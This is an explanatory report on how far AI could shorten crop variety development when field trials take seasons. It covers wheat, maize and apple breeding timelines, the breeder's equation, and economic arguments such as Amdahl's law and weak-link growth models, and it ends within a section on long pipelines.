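# How far AI can speed up crop improvement when field trials take seasons

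## How a new crop variety is bred, tested and released

Plant breeders improve crops by choosing which plants become parents. A breeder crosses two plants with different strengths, grows their offspring, keeps the best and repeats the process. The result is a variety, a set of plants so alike that a farmer who buys the seed knows what will grow. Breeders distinguish a plant's genotype, its genetic make-up, from its phenotype, the traits it shows, such as height, yield or resistance to a disease. The phenotype depends on the genotype but also on soil, weather and farming. Much of a breeder's work is therefore finding out whether a plant looks good because of its genes or because it grew in a good spot.

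*AI and Global Food Security* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that developing a new crop variety can take a decade or more and that AI tools promise to shorten this dramatically. Crop breeding is a good test of a wider dispute over how much AI can speed up research. AI systems can read, calculate and plan much faster than people, but a wheat plant takes as long to ripen as it did before. Faster thinking will help little if slow physical experiments set the pace of research, but it will help a great deal if good predictions can replace most of those experiments.

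### Wheat from first cross to farmer

Wheat pollinates itself, and breeders rely on this to produce a uniform variety. When a breeder crosses two wheat lines, every plant of the first generation (F1) carries one copy of each gene from each parent. Their offspring, the F2, inherit different combinations of those copies, so they differ from one another and do not breed true. Each round of self-pollination halves the share of genes at which a plant carries two different versions. Among the genes on which the parents differed, that share falls from 100% in the F1 to 50% in the F2, 25% in the F3 and 6.25% in the F5. Breeders call this "fixing" the line, and after five or six generations its plants are similar enough to sell as one variety.

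*How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed* ("cultivar" is the technical word for a variety), an undated outline from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's public programme, lists the steps for winter wheat. Farmers sow this crop in autumn and harvest it the next summer, so a field gives one generation a year. The table follows the Nebraska outline to release in year 12. The last two rows add the later seed multiplication, in the order given in the University of Idaho's *Breeding Self-Pollinated Crops*, and the official tests that many countries require.

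| Year | Stage | What the breeders do | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crossing | Cross chosen parents in a greenhouse | 600–900 crosses |
| 2 | Crossing | Grow the F1 in a greenhouse or in Arizona; harvest F2 seed | All crosses |
| 3 | Fixing the line | Sow the F2 in bulk where winters are hardest; infect it with stem rust, a fungus | 1 site |
| 4 | Fixing the line | Repeat with the F3; pick ears from the survivors | 45,000 ears |
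| 5 | Fixing the line | Sow one row from each ear; keep healthy, well-shaped rows | 45,000 rows, cut to 1,500–1,800 lines |
| 6 | Small plots | Weigh the first yields; test the flour | 1,500–1,800 plots at 1 site, cut to 285 lines |
| 7 | Multi-environment trial | Grow one plot of each line at each site | 285 lines, 7 sites, cut to about 56 |
| 8 | Multi-environment trial | Grow repeated plots; mill the grain and bake bread from it | 56 lines, 8 sites, cut to about 25 |
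| 9 | Multi-environment trial | Compare new and retained lines with known varieties | 60 entries, 8 sites |
| 10 | Multi-environment trial | Repeat; send the best lines to regional and state trials | 8–10 lines to regional trials, 4 to state trials |
| 11 | Trials and seed | Repeat; begin growing foundation seed, the stock for later sale | As in year 10 |
| 12 | Trials and release | Repeat; release a line if it has earned it | 1 line |
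| 13–14 | Seed multiplication | Grow registered seed, then the certified seed that farmers buy | Whole fields |
| 2–3 years, where the law requires it | Variety registration | Enter the line in official trials | A few lines |

Nebraska's breeders look at more than 100,000 lines for each variety they release, and they test the released variety in more than 100 location-years (a location-year is one site in one season). Each variety takes at least twelve years, but the programme can release them far more often than that because it runs all the stages at once with different batches of lines.

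Breeders select for yield late in the process. *Genomic Selection in Preliminary Yield Trials in a Winter Wheat Breeding Program* (Belamkar, Guttieri and colleagues, 2018), a study of the same programme, explains that the early choices rest mainly on disease resistance, winter hardiness and the shape of the plant. One reason is a shortage of seed. A single ear provides enough seed for a short row, and it takes further harvests before a line has enough grain for yield plots at eight sites. Private programmes also reduce the number of lines in stages. *Optimizing phenotypic data analysis strategies to enhance genomic prediction* reports that breeders at the German company DSV enter more than 700 wheat lines in trials three years before official registration, about 200 the following year and 69 in the final year.

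Twelve years is relatively fast for a new wheat variety. Germany's plant breeders' association, the BDP, gives twelve to fifteen years from first cross to finished variety. Idaho's breeders release a variety in year 14 and have certified seed in year 16. *Let's Talk Timelines* (Derkatch, 2017) gives eight to ten years for a Canadian cereal line to enter registration trials and about fifteen for it to reach the market, including up to three years of seed production.

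Unlike the process in the Nebraska outline, the United Kingdom's includes compulsory government tests. Nobody may sell seed of a variety there until it is on an official list, and *Only the best varieties get tested in RL trials* (Gosling, 2024) describes the two tests for listing. One checks that the variety is distinct from others, uniform from plant to plant and stable from one generation to the next. The other checks that it has value for growers and users in yield, disease resistance and quality. Together the tests take two to three years, and about 50 new winter wheats pass each year.

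Multiplying seed takes seasons too, though some of them overlap with the official trials. GrainsWest (2015) described how Canadian breeders purify the first seed stock during the registration trials and have roughly half a tonne after about three years. Kansas Wheat described a 15-acre field of one promising line, sown at 15 pounds an acre because so little seed existed. If the state's breeders approved the line, that harvest would become foundation seed, and farmers might buy certified seed one or two years later.

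### Hybrid maize and fruit trees

Maize breeders sell hybrids, the first-generation offspring of two inbred parents, because hybrids can yield far more than either parent. *Module 3. New Line Development and New Line Evaluation* (Mumm, 2021) gives an example in which parents that yield 5.0 and 4.4 tonnes per hectare produce a hybrid that yields 11.5. Breeders keep two separate families of lines, improve each by crossing within it, and judge a new line mainly by how well its offspring with a "tester" from the other family perform. The yield advantage fades when a hybrid reproduces, so seed companies must repeat the cross for each new batch of seed.

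Hybrids nevertheless reach the market sooner than wheat. *Example Commercial Hybrid Maize Improvement Program* (Mumm, 2023) sets out a timetable in which a company makes its first cross in one summer and releases zero to two hybrids in the autumn seven years later. The company saves some time by growing off-season generations in winter, and more by testing yield while it is still developing the lines. In the second summer after the cross, it yield-tests 3,500 test crosses made from lines that are still far from fixed. The trials then expand quickly from 2–4 sites to as many as 75, and in the last year the company plants strips of the remaining hybrids on 50 to 1,500 farms.

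Fruit trees take much longer to breed. A new apple takes 15 to 25 years to reach the market, according to *Recent Developments and Strategies for the Application of Agrobacterium-Mediated Transformation of Apple*, chiefly because a seedling does not flower for five to ten years, sometimes twelve. Growers copy a chosen tree by grafting, so breeders don't have to develop a true-breeding line, but they must wait for the tree to fruit before they can judge the taste. Even then, the first crop can mislead them. *Genomics unlocks the potential of genetic resources for citrus breeding* reports that in Japan's national citrus programme, a tree's first fruit is often worse than its later fruit, and breeders have needed about 22 years from sowing a seed to registering a variety.

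### The breeder's equation

Breeders measure their progress as genetic gain, the yearly improvement in a trait that comes from better genes and not from better farming. A short formula, the breeder's equation, relates it to four quantities:

Gain per year = (selection intensity × selection accuracy × genetic spread) ÷ length of the breeding cycle

Selection intensity is how far the chosen candidates are above the average of all candidates, measured in standard deviations. Selection accuracy is the correlation between candidates' estimated and true genetic values, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect knowledge. Genetic spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' true genetic values, in the units of the trait, counting only the part of each value that parents reliably pass on to offspring. The breeding cycle is the time in years from crossing two parents to crossing the best of their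 offspring.

*Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* (Cobb, Juma and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a rice programme. The breeders test 1,000 lines and keep the best 10 as parents, a selection intensity of 2.665. Heritability, the share of the differences between lines that comes from genes they pass on, is 0.3 in their trials. When breeders judge each line by its own field results, accuracy is the square root of heritability, here about 0.55. The paper's reported gain implies a genetic spread of about 312 kilograms per hectare. One four-year cycle brings 2.665 × 0.55 × 312, or roughly 455 kilograms per hectare, which is about 114 kilograms per hectare a year.

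Increasing only the number of candidates, from 1,000 to 10,000, would take ten times the plots but raise selection intensity only to 3.367 and yearly gain to about 144 kilograms. Increasing only the accuracy of prediction, to a perfect 1, would raise yearly gain to about 208 kilograms. Halving the breeding cycle to two years would raise it to about 228 kilograms, provided that accuracy and intensity did not fall.

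That proviso matters because the four quantities affect one another. A breeder who chooses parents sooner usually has less evidence about them, so accuracy falls. Selecting hard from a few parents leaves less genetic variation for later cycles. The equation also covers only one trait, while a wheat variety must yield well, resist rust and make bread.

### Breeding cycle and time to release

The breeding cycle can be shorter than the time to release, which runs from the first cross to the sale of a finished variety, because a line can become a parent long before it is ready to sell. Belamkar and colleagues point out that breeders in Nebraska can reuse the best lines from the first multi-site trial as parents before the later trials are over. The first multi-site trial falls in year 7 of the timetable, so the cycle could be about seven years while release still takes twelve.

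In *Rapid breeding and varietal replacement are critical to adaptation of cropping systems* (2017), Atlin, Cairns and Das divide the work into three parts: improving the breeding population, selecting commercial varieties from it, and getting those varieties into farmers' fields. The first part depends only on the breeding cycle. For self-pollinated crops such as wheat and rice, they estimate that a cycle takes ten years under old methods with three years of yield trials, and as little as three years with rapid line fixing, one year of trials and selection by DNA. They argue that many public programmes in poorer countries lengthen the cycle needlessly by testing lines to the standard of a finished product before using them as parents.

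Shortening the breeding cycle and shortening the time to release benefit farmers differently. If the rice programme needs twelve years from first cross to release, halving its cycle doubles the yearly gain to 228 kilograms per hectare, but no variety bred from the faster cycles reaches a farm for at least twelve years. Cutting three years from the time to release brings each variety to farmers three years earlier. This puts their yields ahead once by three years' gain, about 340 kilograms per hectare, after which yields rise at the old rate of 114 kilograms a year.

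Methods that speed up breeding may leave much of the testing time unchanged. GrainsWest (2024) reported that quick line fixing and speed breeding, which grows several generations a year under controlled light and temperature, can cut a couple of years from a breeding period of about ten. They do not shorten field testing of the final product. Some breeders separate the two tasks entirely. *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs* simulated a "two-part" programme in which one stream rapidly crosses parents chosen by their DNA, and another draws lines from it and tests them in ordinary field trials.

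### When the ranking of varieties flips

The ranking of varieties changes from place to place. Breeders call this genotype-by-environment interaction, and it is the main reason trials need many sites and years. Two British winter wheats illustrate it in yield data from the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which farmers fund through a levy. The AHDB published the data in *Winter wheat varieties grown in RL trials in 2025 but not added*, which covers varieties that were not added to its recommended list. Yields are given as percentages of the average for standard varieties in the same region.

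| Region | KWS Maximise | SY Nairn | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 105 | 104 | 2.7 |
| East | 105 | 102 | 3.0 |
| West | 107 | 105 | 3.3 |
| North | 97 | 106 | 4.0 |

The two wheats are level on the national average. In the East, KWS Maximise leads by three points, about the smallest difference the trials can detect. In the North, it trails by nine points, more than twice the detectable difference, although AHDB notes that the northern figures are based on limited data. A breeder who tested only in the East would have chosen the wrong wheat for a northern farm.

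In some interactions, one variety leads at every site but by more at some than at others, and a few representative sites are enough to identify the best one. In "crossover" interactions, the ranking of varieties changes between sites. *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize* explains that only crossover interactions require breeders to evaluate candidates in all the environments they are meant for.

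Performance also varies from year to year, and breeders cannot choose the conditions. A dry spring or an outbreak of rust may change how candidate lines rank at the same site from one season to the next. In the Washington Grain Commission's *Keys to a successful plant breeding program*, a Washington State University wheat breeder describes testing lines for at least three years, and usually four or five, before at least two more in the university's variety trials. The breeder explains that farmers sow in autumn without knowing what weather will follow.

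### Phenotyping, genomic prediction and gene editing

Phenotyping means measuring the traits of growing plants. Koo's *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* describes how breeders at CGIAR, the publicly funded network of crop research centres, still do much of this by walking the plots with a notebook or tablet. They are starting to use image-recognition models that measure the same traits from photos taken by phones, drones and field robots.

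Genomic prediction estimates a plant's traits from its DNA. Breeders first grow a "training set" of lines in the field, measure them, and read each line's DNA at thousands of marker positions. Belamkar and colleagues used nearly 27,000 markers on 1,100 wheat lines. They then fitted a model in which a line's yield is the sum of an overall average, a genetic value and an error, and lines that share more markers have more similar genetic values. Such a model can estimate an untested line's genetic value from data on its tested relatives. Using these estimates to choose parents or candidates is called genomic selection. Their accuracy is disputed, but breeders cannot fit the model until they have grown and measured the training set.

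Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place and often leaves no foreign gene behind, whereas a transgenic crop carries a gene from another organism. Editing appeals to breeders because crossing is a clumsy way to move one trait. Crossing a good line with a poor but disease-resistant plant brings in thousands of unwanted genes, which the breeder must then remove by repeatedly crossing back to the good line. A British breeder told CPM Magazine that CRISPR, an editing tool, could put a trait directly into the company's best lines. In apple, *A New Zealand Perspective on the Application and Regulation of Gene Editing* suggests switching off a gene that delays flowering, breeding several quick generations, and then removing the edit by crossing.

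### Thinking, growing and waiting for officials

Nearly all of the twelve years in Nebraska are growing time. Crossing, fixing the line, every yield trial and every round of seed multiplication need plants to reach maturity, and most of these steps need seed from the one before. Koo writes that phenotyping, or measuring plant traits, takes up much of the decade needed to develop a new variety, and expects faster measurement to bring faster delivery. Faster measurement does save labour and let a team handle more plots, but it does less to shorten the calendar because the trait that matters most usually can't be measured until the end of the season. A drone can survey in minutes what took a breeder days, but the grain is not ready to weigh any earlier.

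The official steps also take time mostly because crops have to grow. British and Canadian officials wait two or three years for harvests from their own trials, and then a committee votes. Crops made with gene technology may face a further review, which differs greatly between countries.

Analysing results and making decisions take up little of the time needed to test a new variety. At one trial site in Norfolk, England, growers sowed on 7 October 2024 and harvested in early August 2025. *How a vast data set guides variety recommendations* (Gosling, 2025) reports that in September a committee used the first results to decide which wheats to sow again that autumn. The recommended list, which draws on more than 80 yield trials for its candidates, was due on 1 December. Even if software had made the September decision in a second, growers would still have sown the next crop in autumn.

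In those weeks, breeders choose the parents, drop most of the lines, and decide how many more seasons of trials the rest must go through. Making these decisions well matters more than making them quickly, because a prediction good enough to let breeders skip a year of trials would save more time than they could by working faster in September.

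## The case that seasons and field trials limit the speed-up

Some economists and scientists expect AI to speed up research far less than it speeds up thinking, because researchers spend much of their time on work that faster thinking doesn't shorten. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection* (2023), a written debate about AI and economic growth, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of farming, where plants take a certain time to grow. He makes a similar point about research in general, where scientists alternate between planning and real-world tests, which may involve waiting for a disease to progress or a social policy to take effect. Even Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects AI to speed up biology enormously, counts slow experiments among the limiting factors.

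### Amdahl's law and a ten-year programme

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Engineers now call it Amdahl's law and write it as a formula for the speed-up of a whole process when only one part of it gets faster:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster the part has become. Suppose a breeding programme takes ten years, and thinking and paperwork take up a fifth of that time. If AI does this work ten times faster, those two years shrink to about ten weeks and the programme takes 8.2 years, a speed-up of 1.22. If AI does the work instantly, the programme takes eight years, a speed-up of 1.25. Better thinking cannot raise the speed-up further while the other eight years stay the same.

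Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest is spent growing cells, breeding mice with the right genes, recruiting patients, and waiting for grants and permits. Some mouse experiments give no useful results until the animals are old.

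Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits the speed to the reorganised laboratory rather than the AI. The example also shows how much delay a company can remove from physical work, at least where the delay came from waiting for people and equipment. Capable could get a first result from a mouse within a day, but a trial that measures wheat yield has to wait for the crop to grow.

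For winter wheat, a fifth is a generous estimate, since nearly all of the Nebraska programme's twelve years are growing time. Under Amdahl's law, every week saved also shortens the programme, but outdoors, saving a few weeks helps only if it lets the breeder make a sowing date they would otherwise have missed.

### More researchers and the steps they cannot share

AI could supply far more researchers as well as faster ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, examines how much the extra researchers would help. Trammell starts from the point that a company can at least double its output by doubling its workers, machines and land, whereas two research teams that discover the same thing have achieved little more than one. Extra researchers therefore speed up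 progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

The usual economic models of growth allow for some waste of this kind, so doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. But the models still imply that enough researchers could produce progress at any speed, which Trammell finds implausible. He imagines engineers trying to speed up a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for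 putting them all to use.

He then asks what happens once AI can do all the research that improves AI. Better AI would mean more and better researchers, who would improve AI again. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as this research effort grows, progress explodes as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make growth keep accelerating.

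Trammell gives two reasons why even AI research is hard to divide. A large population of AI researchers must coordinate to avoid repeating work and to learn from one another's results. Experiments also have serial depth, meaning a number of steps that must happen one after another however many workers are available. More computers let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as its sequence of steps.

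In crop breeding, the number of steps that must happen in sequence matters much more than coordination, because most steps need seed from the one before. Plots are easy to divide among sites and teams, and breeders have done so for decades. In Nebraska, going from first cross to release takes about twelve sequential steps, each lasting roughly a year. More land and staff would let the breeders carry more lines through every step but wouldn't remove any steps. The returns to doing more at once also fall quickly. In the rice example of Cobb and colleagues, ten times as many candidates raised yearly genetic gain by only about 26%.

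Trammell is less pessimistic than this use of his argument might suggest. He writes mainly about AI research, and he thinks that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion. He suspects that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing their work. He also points out that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers, for instance by developing better judgement about which experiments to run. With better judgement, breeders could get more from each season even if they could not shorten it.

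### Research as a chain of stages

Economists have built the same intuition into models of how research produces knowledge. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Their example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein, but for a breeder the stages might be choosing a trait, finding a source of it, planning the crosses and running the field trials. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of the four stages to get overall productivity, so a team that can't test its ideas achieves nothing, however good they are.

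However, because the model multiplies the productivity of each stage, an AI that doubles productivity in one stage doubles the total, even if testing does not improve. The limit in this model is that some stages can improve only so far. Agrawal and colleagues measure question-finding by the probability that a team comes up with a question in a given period, and a probability cannot exceed one. A programme that makes 600 to 900 crosses a year already has plenty to test, so more suggestions would add little. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that experiments and clinical trials may keep overall productivity down for a long time.

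Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, impose a stricter limit. They treat tasks as "weak links", each of them essential, so that even an infinite amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Their formula relies on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace some of another. With only two tasks, thinking (T) and trials (E), and weights of one fifth and four fifths, the formula becomes:

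Output = (0.2 × T^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.8 × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both T and E start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The table gives output when T rises and E does not.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0: thinking cannot replace trials at all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
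| 1 | 1.58 | 3.98 | No ceiling |
| 2: thinking replaces trials easily | 2.05 | 50.8 | No ceiling |

The row for an elasticity of 0.5 matches the figures from Amdahl's law, because at that value the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (0.2/T + 0.8/E), whose denominator adds up the time each task takes. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to breeding therefore assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for trials. The multiplication that Agrawal and colleagues use corresponds to an elasticity of 1, where gains shrink but never stop. Most of the disagreement about AI and crops is about which row describes plant breeding.

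Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity well below 1. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the economy, but that figure describes how easily machines replace workers and does not directly apply to replacing yield trials with predictions. In their simulations, growth accelerates slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

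In Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow tasks are the ones that people still do, and they speed up once machines take them over. In Clancy's version of the argument, automating half of the tasks frees workers to help with the other half, which then takes half as long. Neither automation nor extra workers can make grain ripen sooner, so a field trial is a more persistent weak link than the ones these economists had in mind, unless breeders can learn enough without it.

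### More ideas than scientists can test

If experiments are the slow part, scientists who use AI should have a growing backlog of untested ideas. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom and found some sign of this. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

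This evidence moderately supports the case. The scientists described their own work, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A backlog can also grow while progress speeds up, because a laboratory that runs as many experiments as before may now have better ones to choose from.

Records of how scientists use AI also suggest that physical work limits the speed-up. *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's Claude models. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes up about 29% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions, and scientists hardly used Claude for most physical tasks. The study also modelled how far AI might raise research output in statistics and computer science. The estimate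 was about twofold with current abilities, and at most 15 or 16 times if AI did every non-physical step. The researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The figures are far above the 1.25 in the breeding example because statistics and computer science need so little physical work, so a large speed-up in computer science is not evidence of a similar one in wheat breeding.

Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered the survey in *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, mostly because they will finish research tasks faster. All the scientists in the study had joined a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Liao and colleagues also caution that faster work on some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks are still slow.

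*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that even when reasoning is abundant, every model call and simulation costs money, so AI agents must decide how to use each one before any candidate reaches a laboratory. Plant breeders faced a similar choice long before AI, because they had far more lines than plots. A tool that discards poor candidates earlier would therefore help them more than one that proposes additional candidates.

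### What the view implies for crops

If seasons limit how fast breeders can work, a winter wheat that Nebraska's breeders cross in 2027 will be ready for release in about 2038, however good AI becomes, unless they drop some of the steps. New apple varieties would take even longer. Breeding companies would be shorter of plots and greenhouses than of ideas, so they would spend their money on plots and greenhouses, much as Capable spent its money on a laboratory.

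AI could still make each variety better. In the rice example, yearly gain was about 114 kilograms per hectare with a four-year breeding cycle. If AI made selection perfectly accurate and let breeders consider ten times as many candidates, the gain with the same four-year cycle would rise to about 263 kilograms, or 2.3 times as much. No real programme would get that far, since perfect accuracy is out of reach and intense selection uses up genetic variation. Even if seasons and field trials limit the speed-up, then, farmers could benefit greatly from better choices at each breeding step, but the benefit would start to reach them only after the usual wait.

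The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the list of steps is fixed. Nebraska's breeders spend five of their twelve years crossing and fixing the line, which they must do to have a variety at all. The other seven include yield trials, which they run largely because they don't yet know which line is best and because the weather differs from year to year. If good predictions let them drop three of those seven years, they could release a variety after nine years, a speed-up of 1.33 times. Dropping all seven would give a speed-up of 2.4 times, though they would then need extra seasons to multiply the seed. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argues more generally that scientists with vastly more thinking power could run more experiments at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. Clancy replies that nobody knows whether this would work.

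The most direct evidence against this view would be a breeding programme that cut several seasons of trials and still released varieties that did as well as fully tested ones on farms over a run of good and bad years. A programme that halved its breeding cycle without losing accuracy would also count, because people who hold this view treat the length of that cycle as fixed. Faster image analysis or a longer list of promising genes would not count against the view, since they already expect both.

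Trammell proposes an experiment that breeders could adapt. He would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. In breeding, several teams could start with the same parents and number of seasons but widely different numbers of plots and amounts of computing. If the best-equipped teams made far more genetic gain, extra plots and computing could largely substitute for time. If their lead soon levelled off, the number of seasons would be the limit.

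## The case that AI can work around slow trials

Some people accept that experiments are slow but still expect AI to speed up research enormously. They argue that AI will find ways to learn more from fewer experiments, and that running many slow projects at once can still produce fast progress. Amodei (2024) makes the best-known version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls his forecasts guesses, and he heads a company that sells AI.

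### Amodei's five limits

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought they might arrive as early as 2026, and his forecasts cover the five to ten years after they arrive.

He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI. The physical world limits the pace of work, since cells and animals take a fixed time to grow and many experiments must be done in sequence. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. People also impose limits through laws, habits and clinical trial rules. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. A wheat breeder regularly faces at least four of these limits: a crop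 that ripens once a year, few yield records for a new line, unpredictable weather and, in many countries, compulsory official tests.

Amodei thinks these limits are most restrictive at first, and that AI later finds ways around most of them, though they never disappear completely. For instance, it might devise laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or help improve the system of clinical trials. In plant breeding, the equivalents would be growing more generations a year indoors, predicting yields from DNA, and simplifying official tests. Each could reduce the number of harvests a breeder has to wait for, although wheat in the field would ripen no faster.

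Amodei predicts that, with AI, biology and medicine will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He reasons that most progress in biology follows from a few broad tools, such as CRISPR and cheap DNA sequencing, and that scientists make perhaps one such discovery a year. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase that rate at least tenfold. His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

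Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some must build on the results of others. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which averages at least 100 years of progress per year. Both could be true if experiments impose a fixed delay at the start but do little to limit how much progress follows. He describes roughly this situation, with an unavoidable delay and a very large number of projects running in parallel.

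Amodei hopes that AI could bring a second Green Revolution. In the first, from the 1960s, new wheat and rice varieties, fertiliser and irrigation greatly raised harvests in Asia and Latin America. He gives no figure for future yields or for how long it will take to breed a variety, and the passage is in a chapter on economic development, where he is less confident than he is about invention. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress therefore applies to biology and medicine, though his reasoning about delay is useful for crops too.

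### Putting numbers on a bottleneck

People who doubt such forecasts often point to a bottleneck, a scarce or slow input that holds back everything else. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reply that many of these arguments lack numbers. They agree that some resource must eventually run short, but ask how much growth is possible before it does.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times its usual pace. One is that land is scarce. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so output could grow more than sixtyfold before they filled it, even if each extra unit of output needed as much land as it does today. They also find that delays of a few years between investing and producing lower the predicted growth rate only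 slightly. They conclude that growth this fast is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all work.

They also work out how much output rises if AI does some tasks almost without limit and all other resources move to the remaining tasks. Rewritten with the elasticity of substitution (σ), their formula is:

Increase in output = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. If that share is a tenth and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 100. In the breeding example, however, growing and testing plants take up four-fifths of the work, so with the same elasticity output rises by a factor of only 1.56. This is more than the 1.25 that Amdahl's law allows, because the formula assumes that breeders can move the money and staff freed from thinking into trials. They could spend that money on extra plots but not on extra seasons, so 1.56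 is probably too high.

Asking for numbers therefore strengthens the optimists' case about the economy as a whole, but not about wheat breeding, because the slow share of breeding work is large and easy to measure. For crops, they need to show either that AI can shrink that share or that long trials slow progress less than they appear to.

### A long wait with fast progress

A long pipeline delays each new variety, but it doesn't have to slow the yearly improvement from one variety to the next. Breeders can cross promising young lines that are still in trials. They can also start a new batch every year, as Nebraska's breeders do. If each batch improves on the last by the same amount, farmers eventually see that improvement every year, whether a batch takes five years to reach them or fifteen.

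Suppose a breeding programme raises yields by 100 kilograms per hectare a year, and each variety takes eight years from first cross to sale. In year 0, the breeders adopt AI tools that double the gain to 200 kilograms a year but don't shorten the eight-year wait. The table compares this with a programme that keeps the old rate of gain but halves the wait to four years. It shows how much farm yields have risen since year 0, in kilograms per hectare, if farmers always switch to the newest variety at once.

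| Years after the change | No change | Gain doubled, eight-year wait | Old rate of gain, four-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 8 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 2,800 |

Doubling the gain brings farmers nothing extra for eight years, because every variety they buy in that time comes from a cross made before the change. By year 12, it has added as much yield as shortening the wait. By year 24, it has added 1,600 kilograms per hectare, while shortening the wait has still added only the 400 it had added by year 4.

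Breeders could double their yearly gain by combining moderate improvements. In the rice programme that Cobb and colleagues describe, shortening the breeding cycle from four years to three and raising selection accuracy from 0.55 to 0.82 would be enough. A tenfold increase, closer to Amodei's guess for biology, would be far harder. Even perfect accuracy, ten times as many candidates and a one-year cycle would together multiply the yearly gain by only 9.2, and only if the programme did not run out of genetic variation. With a full tenfold increase, the eight-year wait would still matter at first. Farmers would have 28 years' worth of progress at the old rate after ten years, and 128 years' worth after twenty.

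In *A two-part strategy for using genomic selection to develop inbred lines*, Gaynor, Gorjanc and colleagues simulated a breeding programme with rapid recrossing in one part and ordinary variety trials in the other. Over 40 simulated years, it made about 2.5 times as much genetic gain as a conventional programme with the same budget, without shortening the final trials. However, real plants are harder to predict than simulated ones, because in a simulation the researchers decide how the genes work.

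Shorter breeding cycles also raise yearly gain by less than a simple reading of the breeder's equation suggests. Cutting the cycle from three years to two should raise yearly gain by 50% if nothing else changes, but *Stochastic simulation to optimize rice breeding at IRRI*, a study of the International Rice Research Institute's programme, put the increase at 27%. Lower accuracy and a faster loss of genetic variation probably explain much of the difference.

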